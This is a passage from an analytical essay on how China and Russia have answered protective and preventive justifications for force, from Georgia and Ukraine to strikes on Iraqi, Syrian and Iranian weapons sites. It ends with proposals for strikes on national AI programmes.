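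Mentions also increased while China and Russia were vetoing draft resolutions on Syria. A count of mentions measures how acceptable the phrase has become, but it is weak evidence of whether members would fight a government on that basis. One of the four early resolutions was on Darfur, where Sudan's refusal was enough to keep the troops out.

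## Do China and Russia ever justify their own force as protection?

Russia said it was protecting people when it sent troops into Georgia in 2008, Crimea in 2014 and the rest of Ukraine in 2022, each time without the Security Council's authorisation. China has fought several wars beyond its borders since 1949, but it has not justified any of them mainly as rescuing people from their own government.

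### Georgia, August 2008

South Ossetia broke away from Georgia in the early 1990s. By 2008 Russia had given passports to most of its residents and kept peacekeepers there under a ceasefire agreement. On the night of 7 August Georgian forces shelled Tskhinvali, the region's main town. Russian troops drove them out and then occupied towns well inside the rest of Georgia.

President Medvedev said that the constitution obliged him to protect Russian citizens wherever they were. He and Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, accused Georgia of genocide, and Russian officials said about 2,000 civilians had died. The foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told the BBC that Russia had to exercise its "responsibility to protect", which he derived from the Russian constitution. His version differed from the 2005 principle, which left decisions about using force to the Security Council. In its formal letter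 to the Council, Russia claimed self-defence instead.

In December 2008 the European Union set up a fact-finding mission (IIFFMCG) under the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini, which reported in September 2009. Civil.ge's *EU-Funded Report on August War* quotes its finding that the fighting began with "a massive Georgian artillery attack", which followed years of provocations and violence. The mission held that Georgia's attack was unlawful and that Russia could defend its peacekeepers, but that the Russian advance deep into Georgia went far beyond reasonable defence.

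The mission found less support for Russia's protective claims. It rejected the genocide charge because nobody had proved a specific intent to destroy the South Ossetians as a group, according to Crimes of War's *EU Report Targets Both Sides in Georgia Russia Conflict*. By then, Russian investigators had reduced the count of dead civilians to 162. The mission also held that most of the Russian passports were invalid under international law, so their holders were still Georgian citizens. Russia could not invoke humanitarian intervention either, partly because it had consistently rejected that argument when NATO made it over Kosovo.

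The mission did find ethnic cleansing in South Ossetia, but the victims were ethnic Georgians. South Ossetian fighters burned their villages during and after the war, and Russian forces, which controlled the area, failed to stop them. A state that had intervened mainly to protect civilians should have protected these people too.

### Crimea, 2014

de Waal (2015), in *The Still-Topical Tagliavini Report*, called the mission's findings a useful baseline and a reminder of how different the wars in Georgia and Ukraine are. Ukraine had not shelled anyone in Crimea when Russian soldiers without insignia seized the regional parliament on 27 February 2014. Protests in Kyiv had just driven out President Viktor Yanukovych. The new authorities had alarmed many Russian speakers by voting to repeal a law that gave their language official status in some regions, although the acting president never signed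 the repeal.

On 1 March 2014 Putin asked the upper house of parliament for permission to use force in Ukraine, citing a threat to the lives of Russian citizens, "compatriots" and military personnel. In Russian policy, "compatriots" can include people who have never held a Russian passport. Two days later Churkin showed the Security Council a letter in which Yanukovych asked for Russian troops. Moscow could then also argue that Ukraine's president had consented, but Yanukovych had fled and no longer governed.

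International monitors found little sign of the danger. Astrid Thors, who dealt with national minorities for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, visited Crimea in early March and found no evidence of violence against Russian speakers. UN human rights staff reported in April that attacks on ethnic Russians in Ukraine had been neither systematic nor widespread. Russia annexed Crimea on 18 March. Even if the threat had been real, protecting Crimea's residents would not have required annexation.

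### Genocide in Donbas

Fighting then broke out between Ukraine's army and separatists in Donetsk and Luhansk, the eastern Ukrainian regions that make up Donbas. Russia armed and supported the separatists. From 2014 Russia's Investigative Committee brought criminal cases against senior Ukrainian officials, alleging genocide of Russian speakers. On 21 February 2022 Putin spoke of a "horror and genocide, which almost 4 million people are facing", and recognised the separatist regions as states. Three days later he launched a full-scale invasion, saying its purpose was to protect people from abuse and genocide "by the Kiev regime".

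UN monitors counted about 3,400 civilian deaths in Donbas between 2014 and 2021, on both sides of the front line, including the 298 people on Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. Most of them died in the first two years, and only 25 died in 2021. These figures do not fit a campaign to destroy a population, let alone one that was accelerating in February 2022. The European Court of Human Rights has found that Russia controlled the separatist areas from May 2014, which means many of the people it claimed to be rescuing already lived under its control.

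### Ukraine's case in The Hague

Two days after the invasion began, Ukraine sued Russia at the International Court of Justice. The Court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and Russia has not accepted it for disputes about the UN Charter's ban on force. But both states had joined the 1948 Genocide Convention, and Article IX sends disputes about that treaty to the Court, so Ukraine built its case on Russia's accusation of genocide in Donbas. In its *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2022), Ukraine asked the judges to declare that no genocide had taken place there and that Russia could not lawfully act against Ukraine based on a false claim. It also asked for an emergency order to stop the fighting.

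Putin told Russians that the purpose of the war was to stop genocide, but within two weeks Russia told the Court that this was not its legal ground. Russia did not attend the hearing. In its written reply, the Russian Federation (2022) said that its operation was based on self-defence under Article 51, and that Putin's references to genocide described only "a general humanitarian environment". It added that the Genocide Convention "does not provide a legal basis for any military operation".

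On 16 March 2022 the International Court of Justice (2022) ordered Russia, by thirteen votes to two, to suspend its military operations immediately. The order was binding, but Russia ignored it. The Court said that it had no evidence to support the genocide allegation and that it was "doubtful" whether the Convention allowed one state to use force alone on another's territory to prevent genocide. It said a state that suspected genocide could go to the UN, bring a case or use diplomacy. Both findings were provisional, because the judges had yet to consider the merits.

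The two dissenters were the Russian judge, Kirill Gevorgian, and the Chinese judge, Xue Hanqin (The Quint, 2022). Judges do not represent their governments, and Xue's vote did not endorse the invasion. In a declaration, Xue supported the call to end the fighting but thought the order to suspend it had too little to do with rights under the Genocide Convention.

### Why the Court could not rule on the invasion

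In its full written case of July 2022, Ukraine asked the Court to declare that there was "no credible evidence" that Ukraine was responsible for genocide in Donbas, and that Russia's use of force and its recognition of the separatist regions violated Articles I and IV of the Convention. Article I obliges states to prevent and punish genocide, and Article IV says that those who commit it must be punished. Thirty-two states intervened, most to support Ukraine's view that a state breaks these duties if it abuses them to justify an attack.

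On 2 February 2024 the International Court of Justice rejected that view by twelve votes to four. To decide whether it had jurisdiction, the Court considered in *Allegations of Genocide* (2024) whether Ukraine's allegations, if true, could amount to a breach of the treaty. Ukraine said that there had been no genocide to prevent, and did not accuse Russia of failing to prevent or punish one. A false accusation might be in bad faith, but good faith governs how states carry out existing duties and does not create new ones. A court would reject arguments that rested on an abuse of the treaty, but the abuse would not by itself be a breach.

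Ukraine's other argument relied on a 2007 judgment about Bosnia, in which the Court had said that states trying to prevent genocide must stay within international law. The judges replied that this statement had not made the rules on force part of the Convention. If Russia had invaded unlawfully, it had broken those separate rules, over which the Court had no jurisdiction in this case. The judges also said that the duty to prevent genocide does not permit a state to exceed limits set elsewhere in international law. The judgment therefore did not approve the invasion or Russia's reasons for it.

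The Court kept Ukraine's request for a declaration that there was no credible evidence against it. States seldom ask a court to confirm that they have not broken the law, but the judges allowed the request because Russia had allegedly acted against Ukraine based on the accusation, in the middle of a war.

### Russia's counter-claims

Russia told the Court at the preliminary stage that it had never sought to hold Ukraine responsible under the Convention, but in November 2024 it did so. *ICJ's Recent Order in Ukraine v Russia Genocide Case* (Donets, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, 2026) lists eight counter-claims, which accuse Ukraine of committing and inciting genocide and of failing to prevent, investigate and punish it. Russia also wants reparations.

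On 5 December 2025, the International Court of Justice admitted Russia's counter-claims in *Allegations of Genocide* (2025) by eleven votes to four, because they concerned the same events and treaty as Ukraine's claim. The Court gave Ukraine until 7 December 2026 to reply and Russia until 7 December 2027 to respond, so a final judgment is unlikely before 2028. Donets and colleagues, who work on legal cases over Russia's invasion, object that Russia may now seek a finding that Ukraine broke the treaty, even though Ukraine cannot obtain such a finding against Russia.

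In the order, the judges decided only that they would hear the claims. Russia's Foreign Ministry presented it as the Court siding with Moscow, TASS reported. Mamaev (2026), in *РФ подготовила 10 тыс. страниц об издевательствах Киева над жителями Донбасса*, a Russian state media report, quotes the diplomat Rodion Miroshnik saying Russia has prepared some 10,000 pages on the treatment of people in Donbas. Much of this material may document real suffering without showing an intent to destroy a group, the element that was missing in Georgia.

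Foysal (2026), in *The Ukrainian Genocide Allegations Case Revisited after the Russia's Counter-claims Admissibility Order*, thinks Russia has made its position harder. To win, it must prove genocide with "fully conclusive" evidence, whereas it could have defended itself with evidence that was merely credible. Foysal argues that failure would imply the invasion was illegal on Russia's own terms. That would be a strong political argument, but Russia could answer that it had relied on self-defence all along. Winning would not make the invasion lawful either, given what the Court said in 2024 about the limits on what states may do to prevent genocide.

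### China's own record

China described its troops in Korea in 1950 as volunteers helping a neighbour and defending their homeland, and called its wars with India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979 counterattacks in self-defence. China had its best opportunity to make a protective argument in the war with Vietnam. In 1978 Beijing accused Hanoi of persecuting its ethnic Chinese minority and sent two ships to collect them, but the governments could not agree on terms and the ships returned empty. When China invaded the following February, its announcement stressed Vietnamese attacks across the border. It also condemned Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia, although that invasion had ended the mass killings by the China-backed Khmer Rouge.

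China describes its military operations abroad as protective mainly when they rescue its own citizens. After the 2011 evacuation from Libya, Chinese warships evacuated more than 600 Chinese citizens and over 200 foreigners from Yemen in 2015, and others from Sudan in 2023. Officials presented these missions as humanitarian work and care for citizens overseas. The ships did not use force to enter, and China did not claim a right to change how either country was governed.

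China describes its peacekeeping in similar terms. In a 2020 white paper, the government said it had sent more than 40,000 peacekeepers to 25 UN missions, and listed protecting civilians as one of their tasks. But it said that peacekeeping required the consent of the parties, impartiality, and the use of force only in self-defence or in defence of the mandate. In June 2022 Xi Jinping approved trial rules for "military operations other than war", whose stated aims included protecting lives and property. Some foreign commentators thought this resembled Russia's "special military operation". China did not publish the full rules, but it already carried out the operations it named, such as disaster relief and escorting ships.

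Taiwan could become an exception in practice, but China considers the island part of its territory and would call force there an internal matter. China would therefore not need to argue that outsiders may use force to rescue a foreign population.

China has not adopted Russia's protective claims either. It did not recognise South Ossetia in 2008, and it abstained in March 2014 when Russia vetoed a draft that declared Crimea's referendum invalid. It abstained again on 25 February 2022, on a draft deploring Russia's aggression that received eleven votes, according to *The 2022 Russian intervention in Ukraine*, an article in the Leiden Journal of International Law. Chinese officials refused to call the attack an invasion and said Russia had legitimate security concerns. China's twelve-point paper on the war, published in February 2023, began with respect for the sovereignty of all countries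 and did not mention genocide in Donbas. The United States was accusing China of genocide in Xinjiang, which gave Beijing a reason not to support a rule that let such accusations justify force.

### Conviction or imitation?

Russia may accept protection as a reason for war so long as it alone decides who is in danger. Its repeated use of this justification supports that reading, as does a 2009 change to Russian law that let the president send troops abroad to defend Russian citizens. The criminal cases over Donbas began eight years before the full-scale invasion, and Russia will be pursuing eight counter-claims until at least 2027, which suggests that its claims of protection are more than rhetoric.

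The other reading is that Russia copies Western arguments to show how easily powerful states can abuse them. Lavrov borrowed the UN's phrase in 2008 and remarked that people usually applied it to trouble in Africa. Putin cited Kosovo when he annexed Crimea. In his address of 24 February 2022, which Russia attached to its reply to the Court, he recalled that NATO bombed Belgrade without the Council's approval and accused the West of distorting the Council's decisions on Libya. This reading also explains why Russia would not defend the argument in court. If Russia believed in a legal right to stop genocide by force, it had good reason to say so in March 2022, but it told the judges that the Convention gave no such right.

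The record fits a narrow position, in which Russia claims a special right to act for people in neighbouring countries whom it regards as its own, and cites Western wars to deny others the standing to object. Mockery alone does not explain the years of criminal cases, and a sincere belief in protection alone does not explain why Russia left Georgian villagers unprotected. Russia had already taken this position in Georgia three years before it could cite Libya as another example.

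If Russia does believe it may use protective force on its own judgment, it might one day claim to be protecting humanity, but it would not let Washington make the same judgment. Such a claim would also go well beyond its past ones, which concerned particular people near its borders. If Russia is mostly imitating the West, it would condemn a Western attack made in humanity's name and save the argument for later use. Either way, Russia's past claims give a foreign government little reason to expect it to consent to such an attack. China has made no comparable claim, so its critics could not accuse it of abandoning its own precedent if it refused.

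## How have they responded to strikes on nuclear and other weapons programmes?

States that bomb a foreign weapons programme usually claim to protect more people than Russia claimed to protect in Georgia or Ukraine, because such weapons could endanger whole countries. China and Russia agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous, and they have voted for severe sanctions to prevent it. But in statements and votes, they have opposed all the main attacks on such programmes that the Security Council has debated since 1981. Neither has sent forces to stop an attack.

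### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. Israel said that Iraq meant to make plutonium for bombs there, and that bombing the reactor after it started up could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. It called the attack self-defence but did not claim that an Iraqi nuclear attack was imminent. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and accepted inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

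Twelve days later the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, with China, the Soviet Union and the United States in favour. The Council condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. It recognised Iraq's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, said Iraq was entitled to redress, and asked Israel to open its own nuclear sites to inspectors. It did not impose sanctions on Israel, which the United States would not have accepted.

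China voted to defend the safeguards system although it belonged to neither the NPT nor the IAEA at the time. It had also been a possible target itself in August 1969, when a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear installations. Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border a few months earlier. No attack followed, but the question shows that Moscow has not always ruled out such strikes.

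People still disagree about whether the attack on Osirak worked. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in International Security in 2011 that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that the bombing pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger, secret programme. Inspectors discovered the full extent of that programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Opponents of preventive strikes can cite this history as evidence that bombing backfires, though supporters can reply that it also shows how much inspectors may miss.

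### Iraq, from inspections to invasion

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, China and the Soviet Union voted for Security Council Resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes under international supervision. In December 1998, after the chief inspector reported that Iraq was not cooperating fully, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Russia recalled its ambassadors from Washington and London, and China condemned the attack. Even after the inspector's report, neither government accepted that two Council members could enforce the resolution without a new Council decision.

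The same argument recurred on a larger scale in 2002. On 8 November the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, in which it found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, gave it a final opportunity to comply and warned of "serious consequences". China, France and Russia said the same day that the resolution did not allow automatic use of force. When the United States, Britain and Spain sought a further resolution in early 2003, France, Germany and Russia said they would not allow a resolution authorising force to pass, and China supported them. The sponsors abandoned the attempt, and the invasion began on 20 March. They argued that Iraq's breaches had revived the Council's 1990 authorisation to use force over Kuwait.

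Inspectors who returned to Iraq in November 2002 found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and asked for more time. After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The war therefore left China and Russia with two lasting complaints, that the attackers' intelligence had been wrong and that they had treated an ambiguous resolution as permission. Both countries made a complaint similar to the second about Libya eight years later.

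China and Russia did not keep up their opposition to the Iraq war for long after Baghdad fell. In May 2003 both voted for Resolution 1483, in which the Council lifted most sanctions on Iraq and recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers. The vote shows that they may accept the results of a war they refused to authorise, although it did not make the invasion lawful.

### Sanctions without force

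North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later, the Council unanimously condemned the test in Resolution 1718 as a clear threat to international peace and security. It banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons, luxury goods, and nuclear and missile equipment. The United States wanted to invoke Chapter VII in general terms, but China and Russia insisted on limiting the measures to Article 41 sanctions. The Council also stated that any additional measures would require a further decision.

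China and Russia took the same approach to Iran, voting for six resolutions on its nuclear programme between 2006 and 2010. The strictest was Resolution 1929, which passed in June 2010 by twelve votes to two, with Lebanon abstaining. Brazil and Turkey voted against it because they had just negotiated a compromise with Iran. The Council banned sales of most heavy weapons to Iran and barred Iran from working on missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. It again acted under Article 41, and stressed that nothing in the resolution compelled states to use force. The sponsors of the Syria draft of January 2012 used almost the same words.

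Russia went further than Resolution 1929 required. In September 2010 President Medvedev banned delivery of the S-300 air-defence missiles that Iran had ordered. The missiles would have made Iran's nuclear sites harder to bomb. Putin lifted the ban in 2015. Sanctions also benefited China and Russia because they gave Washington an alternative to war, and both states could use the negotiations to protect their own trade, including China's purchases of Iranian oil.

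This cooperation has since weakened. China and Russia vetoed new sanctions on North Korea in May 2022. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the existing sanctions, and China abstained. The panel had been examining North Korean arms supplies to Russia, which was using them in Ukraine.

### Syria's chemical weapons sites, 2018

The American, British and French strikes on Syria on 14 April 2018 combined a protective argument with an attack on a weapons programme. A week earlier, a chemical attack had killed dozens of people in Douma, near Damascus. The strikes hit a research centre and two storage sites that the three governments linked to Syria's chemical weapons. Britain openly justified them as humanitarian intervention, arguing that international law allowed force in exceptional cases to relieve overwhelming suffering.

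Russia proposed a resolution condemning the strikes on the same day. Only China and Bolivia voted with it, while eight members voted against and four abstained. China objected that the attackers had bypassed the Council, and it called for an impartial investigation first, which international inspectors were just arriving to begin. In January 2023 investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the chlorine that killed 43 people in Douma, but Russia rejected the finding. Inspectors' findings therefore do not guarantee agreement about the danger, especially when they incriminate an ally.

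### The strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, saying Iran was close to building nuclear weapons. On 22 June American aircraft dropped fourteen of the largest US bunker-busting bombs on the uranium enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at a third site, at Isfahan. President Trump said the aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and end the nuclear threat. The United States later told the UN Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel.

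Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, far above what power stations need and close to the roughly 90 per cent usual in weapons. The day before Israel attacked, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, with China, Russia and Burkina Faso voting against. But the agency had not found proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

At an emergency meeting on 22 June, China's UN ambassador condemned the American attack on Iran, saying that it violated Iran's sovereignty and the UN Charter and struck sites under IAEA safeguards (Fu, 2025, *Remarks on Iran by China's Permanent Representative to the UN*). He argued that diplomatic means had not been exhausted and that force could not bring peace to the Middle East.

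Two days later Fu attacked the legal reasoning more directly. Xinhua (2025) reported that he said Israel and the United States had used force on the grounds of "possible future threats", and that bombing inspected facilities set a bad precedent. Shi (2025) reported in *China urges ceasefire and dialogue on Iran nuclear issue at UN* that Fu also said Iran should keep its promise not to develop nuclear weapons. Fu blamed the crisis on the United States, which had left the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions.

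Russia's ambassador was harsher in *Statement by the Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia at a UNSC Briefing*. Nebenzia (2025) said that nobody had authorised the attack and that Washington saw itself as "the highest judge in the land". He cited Resolution 487 and recalled Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, holding up a vial in the same chamber in 2003 to argue that Iraq had banned weapons. He also complained that the IAEA inspected Iran more than any other state, while Israel had never joined the NPT.

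Nebenzia accused Washington of gambling "with the safety and well-being of all humanity", because bombing nuclear sites could release radiation. Russia can therefore appeal to the protection of humanity to oppose a preventive strike as easily as an attacker can to justify one.

Fu's phrase "possible future threats" points to the main weakness in the attackers' case. Many lawyers accept that a state may act against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept that it may destroy a capability that might one day make an attack possible. Defenders of prevention reply that waiting is too risky with nuclear weapons, so a state must act while it still can. Davit Khachatryan, an international lawyer, answers in the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* that this logic "has no limiting principle", since any powerful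 state could apply it to a neighbour it feared.

Russia has not applied that standard to itself. In his February 2022 speech announcing the invasion of Ukraine, Putin listed Ukraine's alleged wish for nuclear weapons among his grievances. China has been more consistent on this point.

The argument that the attacks damaged inspections is strong. They cut off the inspectors' access, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in early July, so the agency could no longer check what had happened to the enriched uranium. A state that sees inspected sites bombed also has less reason to admit inspectors. But Fu overstated Iran's compliance in claiming on 24 June that it was still fulfilling its non-proliferation obligations. The IAEA board had found otherwise twelve days earlier, and Iran had kept Fordow secret until 2009.

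China, Pakistan and Russia circulated a draft resolution on the day of the American strikes. It condemned the attacks on inspected sites without naming the United States or Israel, and called for an immediate and unconditional ceasefire, protection of civilians and a diplomatic solution. Trump announced a ceasefire the next day, and the sponsors never put the draft to a vote. The United States could have vetoed it.

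### The dispute over restored sanctions

The next conflict in the Council was about sanctions that China and Russia had once supported. In July 2015 they had voted for Resolution 2231, in which the Council endorsed a deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme and ended most UN sanctions. The resolution included a "snapback" procedure, under which any state in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, and no other member could use a veto to stop their return.

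Britain, France and Germany sent such a notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September four members, including China and Russia, voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. A week later a Chinese and Russian draft to extend Resolution 2231 by six months, to allow more time for talks, failed by the same margin. Under the procedure, the six earlier resolutions came back into force at the end of September.

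China and Russia deny that this happened. UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026), an automatic record of a June 2026 Council meeting, gives their reasons and the European replies. Russia argued that the three European states could not use the procedure because they had broken the nuclear deal themselves and had skipped its process for settling disputes. China said the Council had never agreed that the Europeans were entitled to act, and that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025. Britain and France answered that they had followed the procedure exactly, and that the UN Secretariat and the IAEA treated the old resolutions as binding again.

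The Russian argument has some basis, since the Europeans had kept some sanctions that the deal required them to lift in 2023. But the negotiators designed the procedure so that no permanent member could block it, and China and Russia accepted this in 2015. If the sanctions could return only once the Council agreed that a complaint was justified, either state could have blocked their return.

The dispute then spread to the Council's other work. Russia and China refused to recognise the revived Iran sanctions committee, while European members would not agree on chairs for the other committees unless the Iran committee was included. By August 2026 the Council had gone a record eight months without settling the committee posts, according to Massoud (2026) in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*.

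### The war that began in February 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, two days after American and Iranian negotiators in Geneva had agreed to continue their talks. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Both countries again cited the danger of an Iranian nuclear weapon, but Trump also urged Iranians to take over their government. The two main Chinese and Russian objections, to preventive strikes and to regime change, therefore both applied to the campaign.

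China's first response was restrained. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Military Strikes Against Iran* (2026), a spokesperson said Beijing was "highly concerned" and called for an immediate end to the attacks. Later that day, Fu (2026) said in *Remarks on the Situation in the Middle East* that the two countries had "brazenly launched" the strikes. Security Council Report (2026) noted that China and Russia called the attack an "unprovoked and reckless act of military aggression" in their request for an emergency meeting.

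Others shared part of the complaint. Fortune (2026) reported that at the same meeting the Arab League's observer, Maged Abdelaziz, suggested Israel was hypocritical to attack Iran over nuclear weapons while refusing to let inspectors into its own facilities. But Iran's strikes on Arab neighbours that hosted American bases eventually reached airports, hotels and data centres, and many governments that might have criticised the original attack soon worried more about Iran's response.

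The table shows the main Council votes on Iran after the war began.

| Date in 2026 | Proposal | For, against, abstaining | China and Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Condemn Iran's attacks on its neighbours (Resolution 2817) | 13-0-2 | Abstained |
| 11 March | Urge all parties to stop fighting (Russian draft) | 4-2-9 | Voted yes |
| 7 April | Encourage naval escorts in the Strait of Hormuz | 11-2-2 | Vetoed |
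| 9 June | Hold a meeting on the restored Iran sanctions | 11-2-2 | Voted no |
| 17 September | Renew the panel of experts on those sanctions | 11-2-2 | Vetoed |

China and Russia abstained on Resolution 2817, which let the Council condemn Iran without condemning the United States or Israel. Mishra (2026) reports in *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails* that Fu said China shared the Gulf states' concerns but that the text did not reflect the root cause of the conflict. A veto would have angered Arab governments that both countries wanted as partners.

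The Russian draft named no country and mostly repeated principles that every member claimed to support, but it won only four votes. Latvia's ambassador, Sanita Pavļuta-Deslandes, agreed with its aims but voted against it because Russia was violating the same principles every day. The war in Ukraine has made it harder for Russia to win support for a general rule against force, even when Russia has a good case.

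China was more willing than Russia to criticise Iran. Even when explaining the Hormuz veto, Fu said that China "does not go along with" Iran's attacks on Gulf states or its blockade of the strait. After the April ceasefire the United States and Iran signed a memorandum, but fighting resumed in late June. UN Press' *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge* (2026) reports that at the emergency meeting that followed, Russia's representative defended Iran's right to self-defence, while China's said only that dialogue was the right choice.

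China and Russia could not veto the June vote on holding a meeting because it was procedural, but they blocked a US-backed draft to extend the panel of experts' mandate until September 2027. Euronews' *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (2026) reported that Pakistan and Somalia abstained on the draft. Fu told the Council that forcing through the return of sanctions would damage its unity and obstruct diplomacy, according to China Daily's *China, Russia veto Iran sanctions panel extension at UN* (2026). Negotiations were already deadlocked, and Fu called on the parties to restore the ceasefire.

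### How much help did Iran get?

China and Russia supported Iran mainly at the UN and in negotiations, and neither entered the war on its side. Russia offered to mediate in 2025. In 2026 China and Pakistan proposed a five-point plan for a ceasefire, peace talks and safe shipping. China and Russia also proposed a Security Council draft as an alternative to the Hormuz resolution.

Neither Russia nor China had promised to defend Iran. The partnership treaty that Russia and Iran signed in January 2025 commits each not to help a state that attacks the other, but it does not require them to defend each other. Iran had given Russia more direct military help than the treaty requires, supplying attack drones for the war in Ukraine. China bought most of Iran's exported oil, which helped fund the Iranian government, but this was ordinary trade, though often concealed, and not a response to the strikes.

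After the September veto, the United States accused Russia and China of wanting "to stifle reporting that implicates their own activities in support of rogue regimes", according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). It also warned that without the panel the Council would lose evidence about illicit military cooperation. The United States is at war with Iran, and its accusation does not prove that either state sent weapons. But the veto blocked the UN body best placed to investigate the accusation.

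### Which objections would remain if the danger were proven?

In the cases above, the attackers could rarely show that the danger was both serious and certain. If a weapons programme were a real danger, inspectors had confirmed it, and every government agreed, what could China and Russia still object to?

| Objection | If the danger were real, agreed and confirmed |
|---|---|
| The attackers' intelligence is false | It would fall away |
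| The attackers want to remove the government | It would fall away if they attacked only the programme |
| Inspectors are already monitoring the site | It would weaken, but bombing could still end their access |
| Diplomacy has not been exhausted | It would remain until talks had clearly failed |
| The threat is only a future one | It would remain unless an attack was imminent |
| Bombing could release dangerous material | It would remain for some targets |
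| The attackers have the same weapons | It would remain |
| The Council has not authorised force | It would remain until the Council voted to do so |

Proof of a weapons programme would mostly remove objections about facts, leaving mainly those about who may decide to use force and when. Proof that Iran was building a bomb would have answered Nebenzia's comparison with Powell, but it would not have given the United States the authority he said it lacked. Proof would affect the objection about future threats more than the table suggests, because governments that agreed a weapon was nearly ready might also disagree less about whether the danger was imminent.

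If attackers could treat an inspector's report as grounds for bombing, governments with something to hide would be less willing to let inspectors in. China and Russia could then object that a strike, even one based on reliable findings, would make future inspections less reliable. The attackers could answer that inspections are of little use if nobody acts on what they find, an argument that is stronger when sanctions and negotiations have already failed.

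A strike on an uninspected site would avoid this problem, but one such case gives little reason to expect China or Russia to support it. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in eastern Syria that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been an undeclared nuclear reactor. The Council took no action against Israel. In June 2011 China and Russia voted against even reporting Syria to the Council for hiding the site, though the IAEA's board approved the report.

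If China and Russia accepted the danger, they could remove the last objection themselves by voting to authorise force. North Korea is the closest test of whether they would. It announced its nuclear tests, other governments detected them, and every Council member, including China and Russia, agreed that its programme threatened international peace. The comparison is imperfect because North Korea could retaliate against South Korea with artillery and later with nuclear weapons, a war would have sent refugees across China's border, and the United States chose not to attack. Still, sanctions did not stop North Korea from testing five more devices by September 2017. China and Russia responded by voting for tighter sanctions and proposing that North Korea suspend its tests in return for a halt to large American and South Korean military exercises.

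## Would either accept a strike on a national AI programme to protect humanity?

China and Russia would probably reject an attack on another country's AI programme if the Security Council had not authorised it, even if the attackers said they were protecting humanity. They might let the Council authorise an attack on an isolated state whose programme endangered them too. Either could veto a resolution authorising an attack on its own programme. The Council has never voted on such an attack, so these predictions are inferred from the two countries' conduct over Libya, Iran and North Korea and their statements on AI.

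### Three proposals and their reasons for force

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed legal case for such a strike. Written by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, it proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. The draft treaty would ban training any model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. It would also require owners of more than 16 top-end AI chips in one place to accept monitoring.

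Article XII of the draft covers "Protective Actions" against states that break these rules or never join. It describes ASI as a threat to "the life of all people" and invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Given credible evidence that a state is developing ASI or imminently intends to, any member may sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware. Force is a last resort, and except in emergencies members must first try steps such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. Attackers may not use the threat as a pretext for regime change or taking territory, and they must publish their targets and their conditions for stopping.

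Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base their argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* on each state's interest in its own survival. They argue that a rival that lost control of a powerful AI would endanger every state, and one that kept control could dominate the rest. They therefore expect threatened governments to sabotage such projects, usually by covert means or cyberattack but possibly by striking data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, summarises the argument as a forecast of what great powers will fear and do. This kind of deterrence can work even if China and Russia consider an attack unlawful, as long as they believe it would happen.

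Jacob Stokes, a former member of President Obama's national security staff, writes about American advantage in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. One of the paper's nine recommendations is an exercise in which officials would work out when and how Washington could block a Chinese project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches humans on a wide variety of tasks. Another is to set up diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China.

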